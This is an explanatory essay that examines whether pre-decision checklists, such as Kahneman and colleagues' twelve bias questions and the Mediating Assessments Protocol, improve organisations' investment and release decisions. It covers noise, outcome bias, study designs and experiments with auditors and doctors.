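# Pre-decision checklists and the quality of organisations' investment and release decisions

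## What a pre-decision checklist is, and what would show that it works

A pre-decision checklist is a fixed set of questions that someone must answer about a proposal before an organisation approves or refuses it. Companies use them before building a factory or buying a competitor, and hospitals use them before surgery. Proponents say that checklists lead to better decisions. That claim is hard to test, as an ordinary business decision illustrates.

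*Before You Make That Big Decision* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2011) describes the case of Lisa, the finance chief of a manufacturing company. The head of manufacturing in one business unit wanted a very large investment in a single site. His request had the usual parts, including a revenue forecast and an analysis of the return under several scenarios, but the business had been losing money for some time. Without a checklist, Lisa might have read the figures, added a safety margin to the costs and decided. The checklist led her to ask first where the numbers came from (one important cost was a guess) and whether a new chief executive, who had never chosen to build this plant, would pay to expand it. She concluded that the investment would mainly prop up earlier spending on the same business, and she refused it. Her team later proposed a newer technology instead.

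The manufacturing chief and his colleagues are the recommending team, which prepared the proposal and wants it approved. Lisa is the administrator, the person who asks the questions and judges the answers.

### Forms of checklist

Lisa's questions were mostly about her colleagues' thinking, which makes her list a bias checklist. The questions on such a list concern errors in the proposers' reasoning, such as attachment to money already spent. Kahneman and colleagues wrote a twelve-question bias checklist because they thought executives already concentrate on the content of a proposal and neglect how the team arrived at it.

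A content checklist has questions about the facts or safeguards that a particular type of decision needs. In the same article, a chief executive, "Devesh", finds an acquisition compelling until he realises that he has seen no legal review of the target's patents. Someone who knows nothing about psychology can check an item like that. The weakness is that the checklist's author must have thought of the item beforehand.

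In a scored assessment, the answers are ratings. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Lovallo and his co-authors have the decision maker name a few attributes in advance, rate each one on its own evidence, and reach an overall verdict only after rating them all. They worry that otherwise an early favourite will influence how people interpret everything they learn afterwards. For a plant site, the attributes might be labour costs, technical feasibility, regulation and political stability.

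A gate review is a formal stop between two stages of a project, where someone with authority decides whether the project continues. The reviewer may use any of these lists, or none. A study of gate reviews tests the pause, the power to refuse and the questions together, so it is hard to separate the effect of the questions from the other two.

For many products, the last gate is the release decision, which is whether to put a finished product into use outside the team that built it. The developer of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, has to decide whether outsiders may use it and under what safeguards. The release committee recommends or makes this decision, following whatever procedure the developer has adopted. Like Lisa, the committee must judge a case that other people have prepared.

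### How a checklist could help

The most obvious benefit of a checklist would be catching omissions. People make a coherent story out of the evidence in front of them and tend not to notice what is missing, which is how Devesh came to like a deal even though the patent review was missing.

A checklist could also reduce bias and noise, two kinds of error that are easy to confuse. Bias is error in the same direction across many judgements, while noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, explain the difference with a bathroom scale, which is biased if it always reads four pounds light and noisy if it gives different readings when the same person steps on it twice.

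Noise can be large without anyone suspecting it. The same researchers had employees at two financial firms, about 70 in one and 50 in the other, independently put a dollar figure on identical case files. Executives expected any two employees to differ by 5% to 10%. The average gap, as a share of the pair's mean, was 48% in one firm and 60% in the other, and experience did not appear to narrow it. Investment analysts also seem to differ widely. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes a firm whose analysts valued the same company from the same accounts and differed by 44% on average.

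Asking the same questions of every proposal might reduce this scatter, because it stops each reviewer from picking a different thing to worry about. Reducing bias probably requires questions aimed at specific errors. For example, a team that estimates a construction schedule by adding up the steps is likely to underestimate it, so the administrator can ask for an outside view, a forecast that starts from how long similar projects took. In the McKinsey interview, Kahneman expects that procedures that reduce noise will almost certainly reduce bias too, because they stop people from jumping to an early conclusion. This is plausible, but it presumably depends on the questions, since a committee whose checklist leaves out a whole class of risk could agree completely and still be wrong.

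A checklist can also help colleagues who have doubts but keep quiet. Recommending teams often claim to be unanimous, and when the boss speaks first in a meeting, the others shift their estimates towards the boss's. If the checklist asks about disagreement within the team, doubters only have to answer the question, which is easier than volunteering an objection. It also gives them some protection, because colleagues can see that they are following the rules. Kahneman and colleagues are cautious about how much this helps. They think good debate is still unlikely where one executive has the permanent job of criticising everyone else, and they prefer to rotate the role.

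### How it could do harm

The obvious danger is that a team completes the checklist without changing its thinking. If the administrator asks what alternatives the team considered, a team that has already made up its mind can list two or three implausible ones, which make its own plan look better. Its use of the checklist then lacks fidelity, which is the degree to which people work through the questions rather than just record them as done. Kahneman and colleagues warn against turning their checklist into "compliance" that executives can delegate to a risk unit, and against using only some of the items.

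It is not clear how an organisation should guard against this. Dalal and Bolunmez (2016), in *Evidence-Based Strategies to Improve Workplace Decisions*, recommend holding employees accountable for how they make decisions rather than for the outcomes, and suggest that firms could require people to document their use of a checklist. This protects careful managers who were unlucky, but it also rewards paperwork. If managers' bonuses depend on a completed form, they may fill it in without using the checklist carefully.

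False assurance is a subtler problem, because it can arise even when everyone is sincere. Dalal and Bolunmez advise people to list a few reasons why their preferred option might be wrong, and only a few. Someone who has to find a long list may run out, and conclude from the difficulty that the original choice must have been right. (Their own checklist, rather disarmingly, ends with an instruction to pat yourself on the back.)

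Checklists also take time. Dalal and Bolunmez accept that using a structured method for every workplace decision would cause "analysis paralysis" and burnout, so they reserve regular use for high-stakes and unfamiliar decisions. How much delay a checklist causes is uncertain. A venture capital firm that adopted scored assessments told Lovallo and his co-authors that the routine saved time, but this was the impression of people who had chosen the method.

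Finally, the list may replace judgement. Reviewers may stop looking for problems it doesn't cover, or treat satisfactory answers to every question as a decision. This is most worrying when the proposal is unlike those the list was written for, which is also when Dalal and Bolunmez most want people to use a structured method.

### What counts as a better decision

Judging whether Lisa's refusal was a good decision requires a standard that does not depend on how it turned out. Decision quality is how good a decision was, given what the people who made it knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. Strategic Decisions Group (2020), a consultancy, divides it into six elements: an appropriate frame (the right problem), creative and doable alternatives, meaningful and reliable information, clear values and trade-offs, logically correct reasoning, and commitment to action. It holds that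 a decision is no stronger than its weakest element. Lisa's team was weak on alternatives because it had ruled out a new technology as too risky.

A good result is poor evidence that the decision behind it was good. ChangeThis' *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (2024) gives the example of someone who drives home after too many drinks and arrives without an accident. Few people would call that a good decision, but in less obvious cases the result does sway them. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and money gambles to volunteers, told them how each had turned out, and asked them to rate the thinking behind it. The volunteers gave better ratings when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect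 Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 in a pre-registered study and found the effect again.

Outcomes provide some evidence of how well people decided. Baron and Hershey point out that someone who knows only that a decision ended in disaster, as with a space-shuttle accident, can reasonably start from the hypothesis that people decided badly. Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* notes that consistently better decisions bring better outcomes on average, but it takes many decisions for that average to emerge. Suppose a checklist raises the chance that an approved project succeeds from 50% to 60%, a substantial improvement. An observer who initially thought it equally likely that the checklist works this well or does nothing should, after one success, raise the probability that it works to about 55%. Few companies build enough factories, for example,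 to detect the difference reliably. By ordinary statistical standards, a researcher would need nearly 400 projects approved with the checklist and as many without.

Refused proposals add to the problem, because usually nobody follows them up. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues note that loan officers may wait years to see how an approved loan performs and almost never learn what became of an applicant they turned down. Lisa's company did not make the investment, so nobody can know what it would have earned.

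This gap can flatter a checklist that merely makes people say no. Imagine 100 proposals, of which half would succeed:

| | Approved | Successes | Failures | Success rate | Good proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a checklist | 60 | 40 | 20 | 67% | 10 |
| With a checklist | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 34 |

The company's records would include the improved success rate but nothing from the last column. The checklist avoids 16 failures but loses 24 successes, so the second row is better only if the harm from a failure is more than one and a half times the benefit of a success. That may well be false for a routine product launch, but it may easily be true for a release that could injure people.

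Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by measuring the decision process, such as how many alternatives the team considered or whether it looked at past cases. Process measures are quick to collect and cover refused proposals as well as approved ones. But they are partly circular. If the checklist includes a question about alternatives, teams will list more of them, and a researcher who counts alternatives will find an improvement. Outcome measures, such as the return on the investment or the number of accidents, are what the organisation ultimately cares about, but they are available only later and are affected by luck.

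### What each kind of study can show

The most convincing way for Lisa's company to find out whether its checklist works would be a randomised trial, in which a coin toss decides whether each large proposal goes through the checklist. With enough proposals, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in results beyond what chance would produce must come from the checklist. However, once Lisa has learned the questions, she will remember them when she works on proposals that aren't assigned to the checklist, so the company may need to randomise whole divisions instead. A trial also measures the combined effect of everything participants received. One of the experiments in the review by Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, aimed to reduce doctors' prescribing errors with a checklist, warnings and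 changed default settings together, so its result doesn't show the effect of the checklist alone.

Trials on real decisions are hard to run, so most experiments use volunteers and invented cases. Fasolo and colleagues collected 100 experimental studies of ways to reduce bias in decisions. Of the 32 that tried to change how people think, through training, warnings or feedback, 23 took place in a laboratory and 5 in the field. Only two of the 100 concerned group decisions. Such experiments can show that a technique changes judgements, but not whether it would still work in a meeting where careers depend on the decision.

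A before-and-after study would compare the company's investments before and after it adopted the checklist. This uses real decisions, but the economy and the management will have changed too. Organisations also tend to adopt new controls after a run of failures, and results would have recovered somewhat from an unusually bad period even without the checklist. Comparing the company with similar firms that did not adopt the checklist helps a good deal, if the researcher can find them.

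In a survey, managers report how they took past decisions and how those decisions turned out. Surveys can cover far more decisions than one company takes, and they can show whether careful process and good results go together. They cannot easily establish whether checklists caused the better results, because firms that use checklists may simply be better run. Managers who know that a project succeeded will also probably recall the planning as more thorough than it was. Records written at the time avoid this bias, but completed forms do not show whether people used the checklist as intended.

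A case report from one organisation can show that a checklist is usable and how it might change a decision, as Lisa's story does, but not how often this happens. Kahneman and colleagues present three disguised executives, all of whom averted serious problems. They describe no one who worked through the twelve questions and then approved a proposal that turned out badly. Lovallo and his co-authors are more careful about their venture capital firm. They report that its members identified several investments where they believed they had decided better, but add that the quantitative effects "will take years to assess".

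### Three questions to put to every study

Kahneman and colleagues insist that someone independent of the recommending team administer the checklist, because people cannot see their own biases. Dalal and Bolunmez wrote their list for employees to use on their own decisions. A finding about one arrangement may not carry over to the other, so it matters who administered the checklist. A separate job title does not guarantee independence. An executive who picked the team, or let it know which answer would be welcome, is in effect part of it. One sign of this is that work on the plan has begun before anyone has approved it.

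A study's results may depend on whether the checklist was compulsory, meaning that the organisation or the law required it and nobody could get approval without it. When use is voluntary, the people who choose it are likely to be the careful ones, so good results may come from their habits rather than from the checklist. Those results could shrink once an organisation makes the checklist compulsory, because everyone else then has to use it, including people who will do the minimum.

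Fasolo and colleagues found that experimenters measured different things. Some recorded the size of people's errors, some how prone people were to a particular bias, and some whether people chose the worse option. Surveys may also include managers' own opinions of how well they decided. A checklist could improve any of these measures without increasing the company's earnings or preventing accidents.

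## The twelve-question checklist and the scored-assessment method

Kahneman and colleagues wrote the twelve questions for executives who must accept or reject someone else's recommendation. The questions are based on the claim that people almost never catch their own intuitive errors, but can often catch other people's if they reason carefully. So the executive retraces the recommending team's steps and looks for places where intuition may have misled it.

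Eight years later the same three authors proposed a scored assessment, the Mediating Assessments Protocol, which is meant mainly to reduce noise. There are decent theoretical reasons to expect both methods to help, but nobody appears to have published a direct test of either.

### The twelve questions

The executive considers questions 1 to 3 privately, puts questions 4 to 9 to the recommending team, and uses questions 10 to 12 to evaluate the proposal.

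| | Question | Error it looks for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Could self-interest have distorted the team's advice? | Self-interested bias | Review the proposal with extra care, especially for optimism |
| 2 | Has the team fallen in love with its proposal? | Affect heuristic: playing down the risks of something one likes | Apply the rest of the list rigorously |
| 3 | Did anyone on the team disagree, and did the others listen? | Groupthink: converging on a view because it seems to be winning | Seek out dissenters, discreetly if necessary |
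| 4 | Does the case lean on one memorable success? | Saliency bias | Ask for more comparisons and check how similar they are |
| 5 | Did the team consider credible alternatives? | Confirmation bias: looking only for supporting evidence | Request more options |
| 6 | What would you want to know if you were deciding again in a year? | Availability bias: relying on whatever information is to hand | Keep a list of the data that each type of decision needs |
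| 7 | Where did the numbers come from? | Anchoring: staying too close to an initial figure | Produce new figures from another model or benchmark |
| 8 | Does the team assume that success in one area will carry over to another? | Halo effect | Ask for further comparable examples |
| 9 | Is the team too attached to past decisions? | Sunk-cost fallacy | Look at the proposal as a new chief executive would |
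| 10 | Is the base case too optimistic? | Overconfidence, underestimated schedules, neglect of competitors | Take an outside view; play out competitors' responses in a "war game" |
| 11 | Is the worst case bad enough? | Disaster neglect | Run a premortem |
| 12 | Is the team too cautious? | Loss aversion: fearing losses more than valuing equal gains | Share the risk with the team, or remove it |

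The executive considers the first two questions privately, because asking colleagues whether self-interest has distorted their advice would seem to attack their integrity. The colleagues may not know the answer anyway, since self-deception is more common than lying. Every team wants its own proposal approved, so the executive has to judge whether this team stands to gain more than usual. Another executive in the article, "Bob", runs sales at a services company where senior colleagues want to overhaul the pricing structure and cut prices. If their bonuses depend on revenue rather than profit margins, they could gain from a change that hurts the company.

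Lisa should worry if nobody in manufacturing has raised a concern about so large an investment. She probably can't ask a second team to start again, but she can meet members of the first team privately. Kahneman and colleagues advise her to give particular weight to the views of anyone who disagreed despite the pressure to conform.

The next six questions require most of the investigation. Lisa had already found that one important cost was a guess. If she also learned that the team had based its budget on an earlier project, she could work out a figure in a different way, for instance from a simple model of what other divisions had spent on their investments. Her figure would be meant to make the team reconsider its assumptions, and it need not be better than theirs to do so. The team needs this prompt because people can't ignore an anchor, such as the earlier budget, even though they believe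 they can. Kahneman and colleagues cite a simulated case in which judges rolled dice before passing sentence. The dice affected the sentences, though the judges would have denied it.

Lisa's team also pointed to a much-admired company in another cyclical industry. That company had doubled a moderately successful manufacturing investment, which paid off when the economy recovered. Even if Lisa disregarded the comparison, it would still leave her with a vague good impression of the plan. It is better for her to find out what the team knows about the other company's decision and how much of the success was lucky timing. She can then ask which less successful companies invested in a declining business and what happened to them.

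Question 6 brings a content checklist into the bias checklist. Devesh, who nearly overlooked the patents, could use his experience of past acquisitions to list the information he needs for each type of deal, with one list for buying technology and another for buying access to customers. The two forms of checklist therefore overlap more in practice than their definitions suggest.

The last group concerns the forecasts. Organisations often confuse a forecast, which should be accurate, with a target, which should be ambitious, and this makes optimism worse. Asking the team to revise its estimates won't correct the optimism, so the executive has to supply the outside view. Lisa could choose the comparable projects herself and have the team set aside everything it knows about its own plant. For the worst case, Devesh's team could hold a premortem, imagining that the acquisition has failed because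 key managers left or the acquired company's main products had technical problems.

Only question 12 is aimed directly at excessive caution. Lisa's colleagues had ruled out the newer technology as too risky, perhaps because nobody wanted to be responsible for a failure, and she could encourage them to reconsider by explicitly sharing the responsibility. Most of the other questions give reasons to refuse a proposal or send it back, which risks losing good proposals, as described earlier. However, the three executives in the article did not all refuse. Bob rejected the price cut and got a targeted marketing plan instead, while Devesh bought the company after further investigation significantly lowered the price.

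### The rules of use and the evidence for the list

Kahneman and colleagues say that whoever administers the checklist must be independent of the team making the recommendation and should work through every question. They expect people to be tempted to skip some, because each question looks sensible and unsurprising on its own.

They would also keep the list for decisions that are both important and recurring, such as approving research projects, large capital spending or medium-sized acquisitions. Under this rule, Lisa should use it for a decision about a factory but not for her department's operating budget. The rule is presumably loose, since a company would not repeat Bob's overhaul of an entire pricing structure every year.

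The challenger's role rotates because a permanent critic soon loses political capital. One company calls its challengers "provocateurs" and makes the role a stage in training future leaders. Another brings in outside experts to criticise its strategic plans. Rotation has a drawback that the article doesn't discuss. A first-time provocateur knows less about how factory projects usually turn out than someone who has reviewed fifty proposals for them. The organisation could reduce this problem by keeping records of past projects for each new challenger to use.

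None of the article's evidence comes from a test of the twelve questions. The article cites a McKinsey survey of more than 1,000 major investments, in which companies that worked to reduce bias reported higher returns. (Sibony was a McKinsey director at the time.) It also tells the stories of the three executives, whose identities are disguised, and draws an analogy with surgery, where teams that used a safety checklist completely and routinely had fewer deaths and complications.

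The surgical analogy seems weak to me as evidence for a bias checklist, even if one accepts the surgical results. -

Whether a team has fallen in love with its proposal is a matter of opinion, unlike whether a patient has an allergy, which a nurse can check and answer yes or no. The argument also relies on one memorable success, which is the kind of reasoning question 4 is meant to detect.

### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

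The twelve questions have no scale, and no rule for how many bad answers should lead to rejection. Two administrators could apply the whole list to Lisa's plant and reach opposite decisions. The Mediating Assessments Protocol addresses this kind of variation, or noise, more directly. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein give noise reduction as a primary aim of the method in *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a passage from their 2021 book *Noise*. A mediating assessment is a rating of one aspect of a proposal that comes between the evidence and the final decision. The idea comes from job interviews, where interviewers who rate several traits separately tend to judge candidates more accurately.

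Lovallo and his co-authors show how a board could use the protocol to decide on an acquisition:

1. **Fix the aspects in advance.** The decision maker names a handful that matter, such as extra revenue from combining the companies, hidden liabilities and cultural fit. For a recurring decision, the organisation does this once.
2. **Rate each aspect on its own evidence.** The team investigating the deal ends each chapter of its report with a rating of how strongly that chapter's evidence favours or opposes the purchase. It ignores the other chapters, and also how important the topic is.
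3. **Review the ratings one at a time.** Board members consider each proposed rating individually, then as a group, and accept or amend it. They refrain from general comments about the deal.
4. **Reach the overall judgement last.** The board looks at all the ratings together, discusses the deal as a whole and votes.

The board can stop early if it finds a deal-breaker such as accounting fraud. It should start with any aspects on which the whole decision depends. For example, there is little point in rating the cost of a new technology before finding out whether it works.

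The 2021 version adds that ratings should use an outside view wherever possible, and that people who repeatedly make the same type of decision should rate each case relative to others. The venture capital firm in the 2019 article compared new founders with a "slate" of dozens its members had met. Members asked which founder on the slate a new founder most resembled on a particular skill, rather than calling her "strong", which colleagues could read as praise or as faint doubt. The firm also banned summary narratives about an investment until members had reviewed every rating.

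These steps reduce different kinds of noise. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) distinguishes level noise, where some judges are consistently harsher than others, from pattern noise, where judges value different attributes. A shared slate should reduce level noise, because it gives all judges the same reference points. Having every judge score the same aspects should reduce pattern noise, because nobody can ignore hidden liabilities and concentrate on the management team.

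Some pattern noise will remain because the protocol has no explicit weights, so two board members can agree on every rating and still disagree about the deal. Lovallo and his co-authors accept this because executives reject weighting schemes as mechanical, and because a fixed formula leaves no room for interactions between aspects. They want to postpone intuition rather than abolish it, and Kahneman said in an interview carried by the NZ Herald that an essential purpose of the protocol was "basically to delay intuition".

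Letting executives overrule the ratings may be a sensible concession, but it may also reduce accuracy somewhat. Neumann et al. (2021) found that a brief educational exercise led people to rely more on a decision rule when predicting others' performance. Their predictions improved, but only temporarily. Executives may likewise drift back to their first impressions.

The protocol has two other weaknesses. The first is that it assesses only the aspects on its list. Lisa's plant might have scored well on labour costs, technical feasibility and regulation while still being an attempt to rescue earlier spending. The ratings would have revealed that only if someone had thought to include it as an aspect, whereas question 9 of the checklist would have revealed it anyway.

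The second problem is that, in the acquisition example, the deal team proposes the ratings. The team may well want the deal to go ahead, and board members see its ratings before settling on their own. According to the 2011 article's account of anchoring, they will not be able to disregard the team's ratings. A board could easily avoid this by having members read the evidence and write down their ratings before seeing the team's.

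### Why scoring comes before discussion

The case for private scores is partly mathematical. Suppose that several people estimate the value of the same company. Each person's error has a part that is common to judgements of this kind, the bias, and a random part that averages zero, whose standard deviation is the noise. Squaring the error and averaging over many judgements gives

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

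The cross term disappears because the random part averages zero. If the bias is $15 million and the noise is $20 million, the mean squared error is 225 + 400 = 625, or a typical error of $25 million. Eliminating the bias would reduce the typical error to $20 million, and eliminating the noise would reduce it to $15 million. So an organisation can gain a lot by reducing noise even if it doesn't know the direction of its bias.

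One way to reduce noise is to average several people's judgements. If each has standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n judgements is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term shrinks as more people join, because their separate errors cancel. The first term doesn't shrink at all, because it comes from errors they share. With σ = 20 and n = 4:

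| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Variance of the average | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 15.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, four judges are worth fewer than two independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would only reduce the standard deviation to about 14.1, the same as two independent judges.

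Discussion tends to make the assessors' errors more correlated, for instance when everyone shifts towards the view of a chair who speaks first. The average score then looks like a consensus of four people but contains little more information than one person's view. If the assessors write down their scores before the discussion, their errors stay separate and can cancel out in the average.

The protocol keeps the aspects separate for a similar reason. If an impressive product demonstration leads someone to overrate the management, market and finances as well, those errors will reinforce each other in the overall judgement.

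The formula does not show that committees should avoid discussion. Averaging does not reduce the bias, so in the example above, four independent judges would still have a typical error of about 18. Discussion might reduce the bias if someone in the room knows why such estimates usually come out too high. It might also make each person's estimate less noisy. If discussion raised the correlation from 0 to 0.5 and left the bias unchanged, it would have to reduce each person's standard deviation from 20 to about 12.6 to keep the average equally accurate. That is a large reduction, but it is possible if one member knows something important that the others don't.

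Private scoring stops board members from influencing one another's scores through discussion, but members who have read the same report or had the same training may still make the same mistake.

### Tests of the protocol

No published study appears to compare committees that used the whole protocol with committees that did not. The main evidence from practice is still the venture capital firm's favourable impression of its own decisions. Sydney Business Insights' *making better decisions every time*, a University of Sydney article about the protocol, nevertheless promises "a better decision every time", which no method could deliver when outcomes depend partly on luck.

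The closest evidence on the order of scoring and discussion comes from a different fund, and it raises a problem for the protocol. *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) uses the internal records of an American venture capital firm that runs an accelerator, a programme giving young companies money and training. The records cover ten intakes between 2017 and 2019, with scores from 24 of the firm's partners and employees. The firm expected them all to score every remaining applicant. They first rated the product's market potential, the management team and the progress so far, working alone from a written application without seeing each other's scores. The best applicants then had two rounds of joint interviews. After each interview the judges discussed the company and gave individual scores, and the firm used the average from the second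 round to choose its investments.

Fitzgerald and Ray compared the companies for which the two sets of scores led to different decisions. The firm had funded 94 companies that would have missed out under the solo scores, and had rejected 88 that would have been selected. The 94 were less likely than the 88 to go out of business, and they later raised more money at higher valuations.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of discussion, because the later scores also drew on two interviews with the founders and should have been better even if the judges had never spoken to each other. The firm also gave the 94 companies $150,000 to $200,000 each and a 12-week training programme, while the 88 got neither. Some of the difference in survival and fundraising may therefore come from that help rather than from better selection. In addition, the fund did not use the full protocol, since the judges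 gave a single overall score after each interview.

The results on favouritism are harder to explain away. When judges worked alone, those who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or schooling scored the company 8% to 11% higher than other judges did. After the interviews and discussions, Fitzgerald and Ray could no longer detect a significant effect, even where the same judge had scored the same company at both stages. They suggest that having to justify their views to colleagues made judges pay more attention to things like revenue and users. The extra information may still have caused most of the change, because the favouritism had been strongest where there was little hard information about the company. But the results are at least some evidence that judges who score privately can keep a prejudice that discussion would have exposed.

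A compromise is to let people talk and then have them score separately, as in the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes participants giving a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, which a formula combines, so the group doesn't have to reach a consensus. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped develop the method, credits it with accurate predictions of which scientific findings would hold up when repeated. Somebody can later check those predictions, but it is much harder to check whether a board was right to refuse a proposal.

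Some of the protocol's components have better evidence, mostly from hiring. *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, a 2025 systematic review, found eight studies of added structure, such as predefined criteria and rating scales with described levels. Seven reported an improvement. In one, evaluators chose the weights for their criteria before they read the applications, which eliminated the gender preference that male raters typically showed. This is some support for explicit weights, which Lovallo and his co-authors advise against. However, six of the eight studies concerned hiring or shortlisting, and the review was about unequal treatment of groups, so it is weak evidence on whether structure helps a board pick profitable investments.

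An organisation could test part of the protocol without waiting years for returns by running a noise audit, a comparison of independent judgements like the one at the two financial firms. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) proposes regular noise audits for cancer doctors, who often differ in how they outline a tumour before radiotherapy. To test whether the protocol reduces noise, a company could give the same invented proposals to two randomly chosen sets of managers, one using the protocol and one deciding as usual, and compare how widely judgements vary within each set. To test whether it also reduces bias, the company would need cases with known outcomes, such as old proposals that the managers had never seen.

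## Laboratory experiments and studies of structured judgement

Nobody seems to have tested the twelve questions or the full protocol, but many experiments have tested similar lists. In a typical experiment, researchers give professionals a prepared case, such as a company's accounts or a patient's heart trace, and give only some of them a checklist. The researchers usually know the right answer already, so they don't have to wait years to find out who judged well. They tell those given the checklist to use it, which makes its use compulsory in a weak sense, although nobody needs approval for anything.

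Lists remind people of considerations they would otherwise miss. *A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) describes an experiment in which business students wrote down their objectives in choosing a summer internship and then saw a master list of objectives that other people had suggested. The average student ticked 15 items on the master list but had thought of only about half of them unaided. It is less clear that these reminders improve judgement, and the experiments with auditors are discouraging.

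### Auditors and red flags

Auditors must judge how likely it is that a company's managers have falsified its accounts. Audit firms commonly give them a red-flag questionnaire, a content checklist of warning signs such as heavy debt, high turnover among senior managers or the threat of bankruptcy.

Pincus (1989) ran an early experiment, which Wood summarises in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*. Some auditors completed a red-flag questionnaire and others judged unaided. In a case without fraud, the questionnaire made no significant difference. In a case with fraud, the auditors who used it rated the risk lower than those who did not.

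In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) gave 69 auditors a real fraud case from the US securities regulator's enforcement files. Auditors who used a standard risk checklist rated the risk lower than those without one. Some auditors also received a standard audit programme, a ready-made plan of tests, and they designed less effective plans for this fraud than auditors who had no standard programme. Auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan better tests, but they were more willing to consult fraud specialists. By lowering risk ratings, the checklist therefore presumably made auditors less likely to ask for help.

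When auditors using a checklist give a fraudulent company a lower risk rating, the checklist may have made them worse at telling fraudulent companies from honest ones, or it may have made them less suspicious of every company. Lower suspicion is a mistake when the accounts are false but an improvement when they are honest. Asare and Wright used only a fraudulent company, so their results fit either explanation. Pincus also used an honest company and found no significant drop in its rating, which suggests that her auditors had become worse at telling the two apart.

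Pincus thought that auditors with a questionnaire might consider fewer relevant facts than auditors who had to search for facts themselves. She also suspected that unaided auditors concentrate on bad signs, whereas those using a questionnaire also consider good and neutral ones. If a company passes 15 items on a 19-item list, it can look fairly healthy even when the other four reveal serious problems.

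Wood tested another explanation, dilution, in which irrelevant facts weaken the influence of relevant ones. Whether a company has cut one of its 11 paid holidays tells an auditor nothing about fraud. But an auditor who is comparing the company with a list of warning signs may notice that this fact doesn't match any of them, and wrongly count it as reassuring. Wood gave 140 auditors, with about three years' experience on average, a case about a textbook publisher. The signs of fraud were strong in some versions and weak in others, and some versions included irrelevant facts. About half of the auditors had to tick off warning signs as they read. They then rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher):

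| Signs of fraud | Irrelevant facts included | Average rating with checklist | Average rating without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Weak | Yes | 4.82 | 5.37 |
| Strong | No | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| Strong | Yes | 6.50 | 6.60 |

On average, irrelevant facts lowered the ratings by 0.63 among auditors with the checklist and raised them by 0.15 among the others. Wood concludes that the checklist impaired judgement, but this seems too strong. The difference is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), and the p-value would be about 0.08 on the usual two-sided test. The table can also be interpreted more favourably to the checklist. When the signs of fraud were strong and every fact was relevant, auditors with the checklist were nearly a point more suspicious than those without it. When irrelevant facts were added, the two groups were about level. The checklist users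 were noticeably less suspicious than the others only when the signs of fraud were weak, when less suspicion may well have been right.

A checklist can also reassure people about something it doesn't cover. Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker (2013), in *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*, asked 55 experienced auditors in the Netherlands to judge a fictitious company whose accounting was aggressive but broke no explicit rule. Half of them first completed a checklist of legally required disclosures. The company had made all of these disclosures, but that had no bearing on whether its accounting methods were appropriate. Auditors who had completed the checklist nevertheless found the methods more acceptable. The effect was stronger when the researchers told auditors that the company's management, rather than an independent audit committee, had hired them. The published version, *Disclosure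 Checklists and Auditors' Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2017), uses two cases and emphasises this influence of management most. The result supports Kahneman and colleagues' rule about independence, since a reviewer who depends on the recommending team may treat a completed checklist as permission to agree with the team.

Some checklists have helped auditors. Van Rinsum and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors with a questionnaire about a company's internal controls found more weaknesses than auditors without one. These auditors were looking for particular faults, which are perhaps easier to put on a list than an overall impression of dishonesty. Van Rinsum and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a checklist did not help auditors assess fraud, but a more advanced expert system helped them distinguish fraudulent companies from honest ones.

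This roughly fits Boritz and Timoshenko's argument in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing* (2014) that some of the criticism of checklists applies only to generic lists whose users combine the answers in their heads. They recommend tailoring the list to the client and combining the answers with a formula. Wood suggests something similar or, alternatively, having a junior auditor complete the checklist and a more experienced one judge the risk.

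Another remedy is to make people explain how the signs fit together. According to *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks when a prompt made them link the red flags to what the managers were trying to achieve. Bierstaker, Hanes Downey and colleagues (2022), in *Fraud Risk Assessment*, report that auditors assessed risk better after reading a one-page story of a real fraud than after using a traditional checklist. A checklist presents the signs of a fraud separately, and auditors don't always seem to connect them.

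### Bias checklists and content checklists in diagnosis

The auditors' lists were all content checklists, so those experiments don't show whether a bias checklist would work better. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) compared the two types directly in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*. They had 61 doctors, 40 in their first year of specialist training and 21 training as cardiologists, read 20 heart traces. They randomly gave each doctor a bias checklist, a content checklist or just a general instruction to review the reading carefully. The researchers had designed half of the traces to mislead, and doctors made more errors on those. Neither checklist significantly reduced errors overall, and the bias checklist did not help even on the misleading traces.

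AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, describes a second comparison, by Shimizu and colleagues, in which medical students diagnosed written cases. In the difficult cases, a content checklist of possible diagnoses made students more accurate, while a bias checklist did not. In the easy cases, using a checklist made them less accurate, perhaps because they abandoned a correct first answer.

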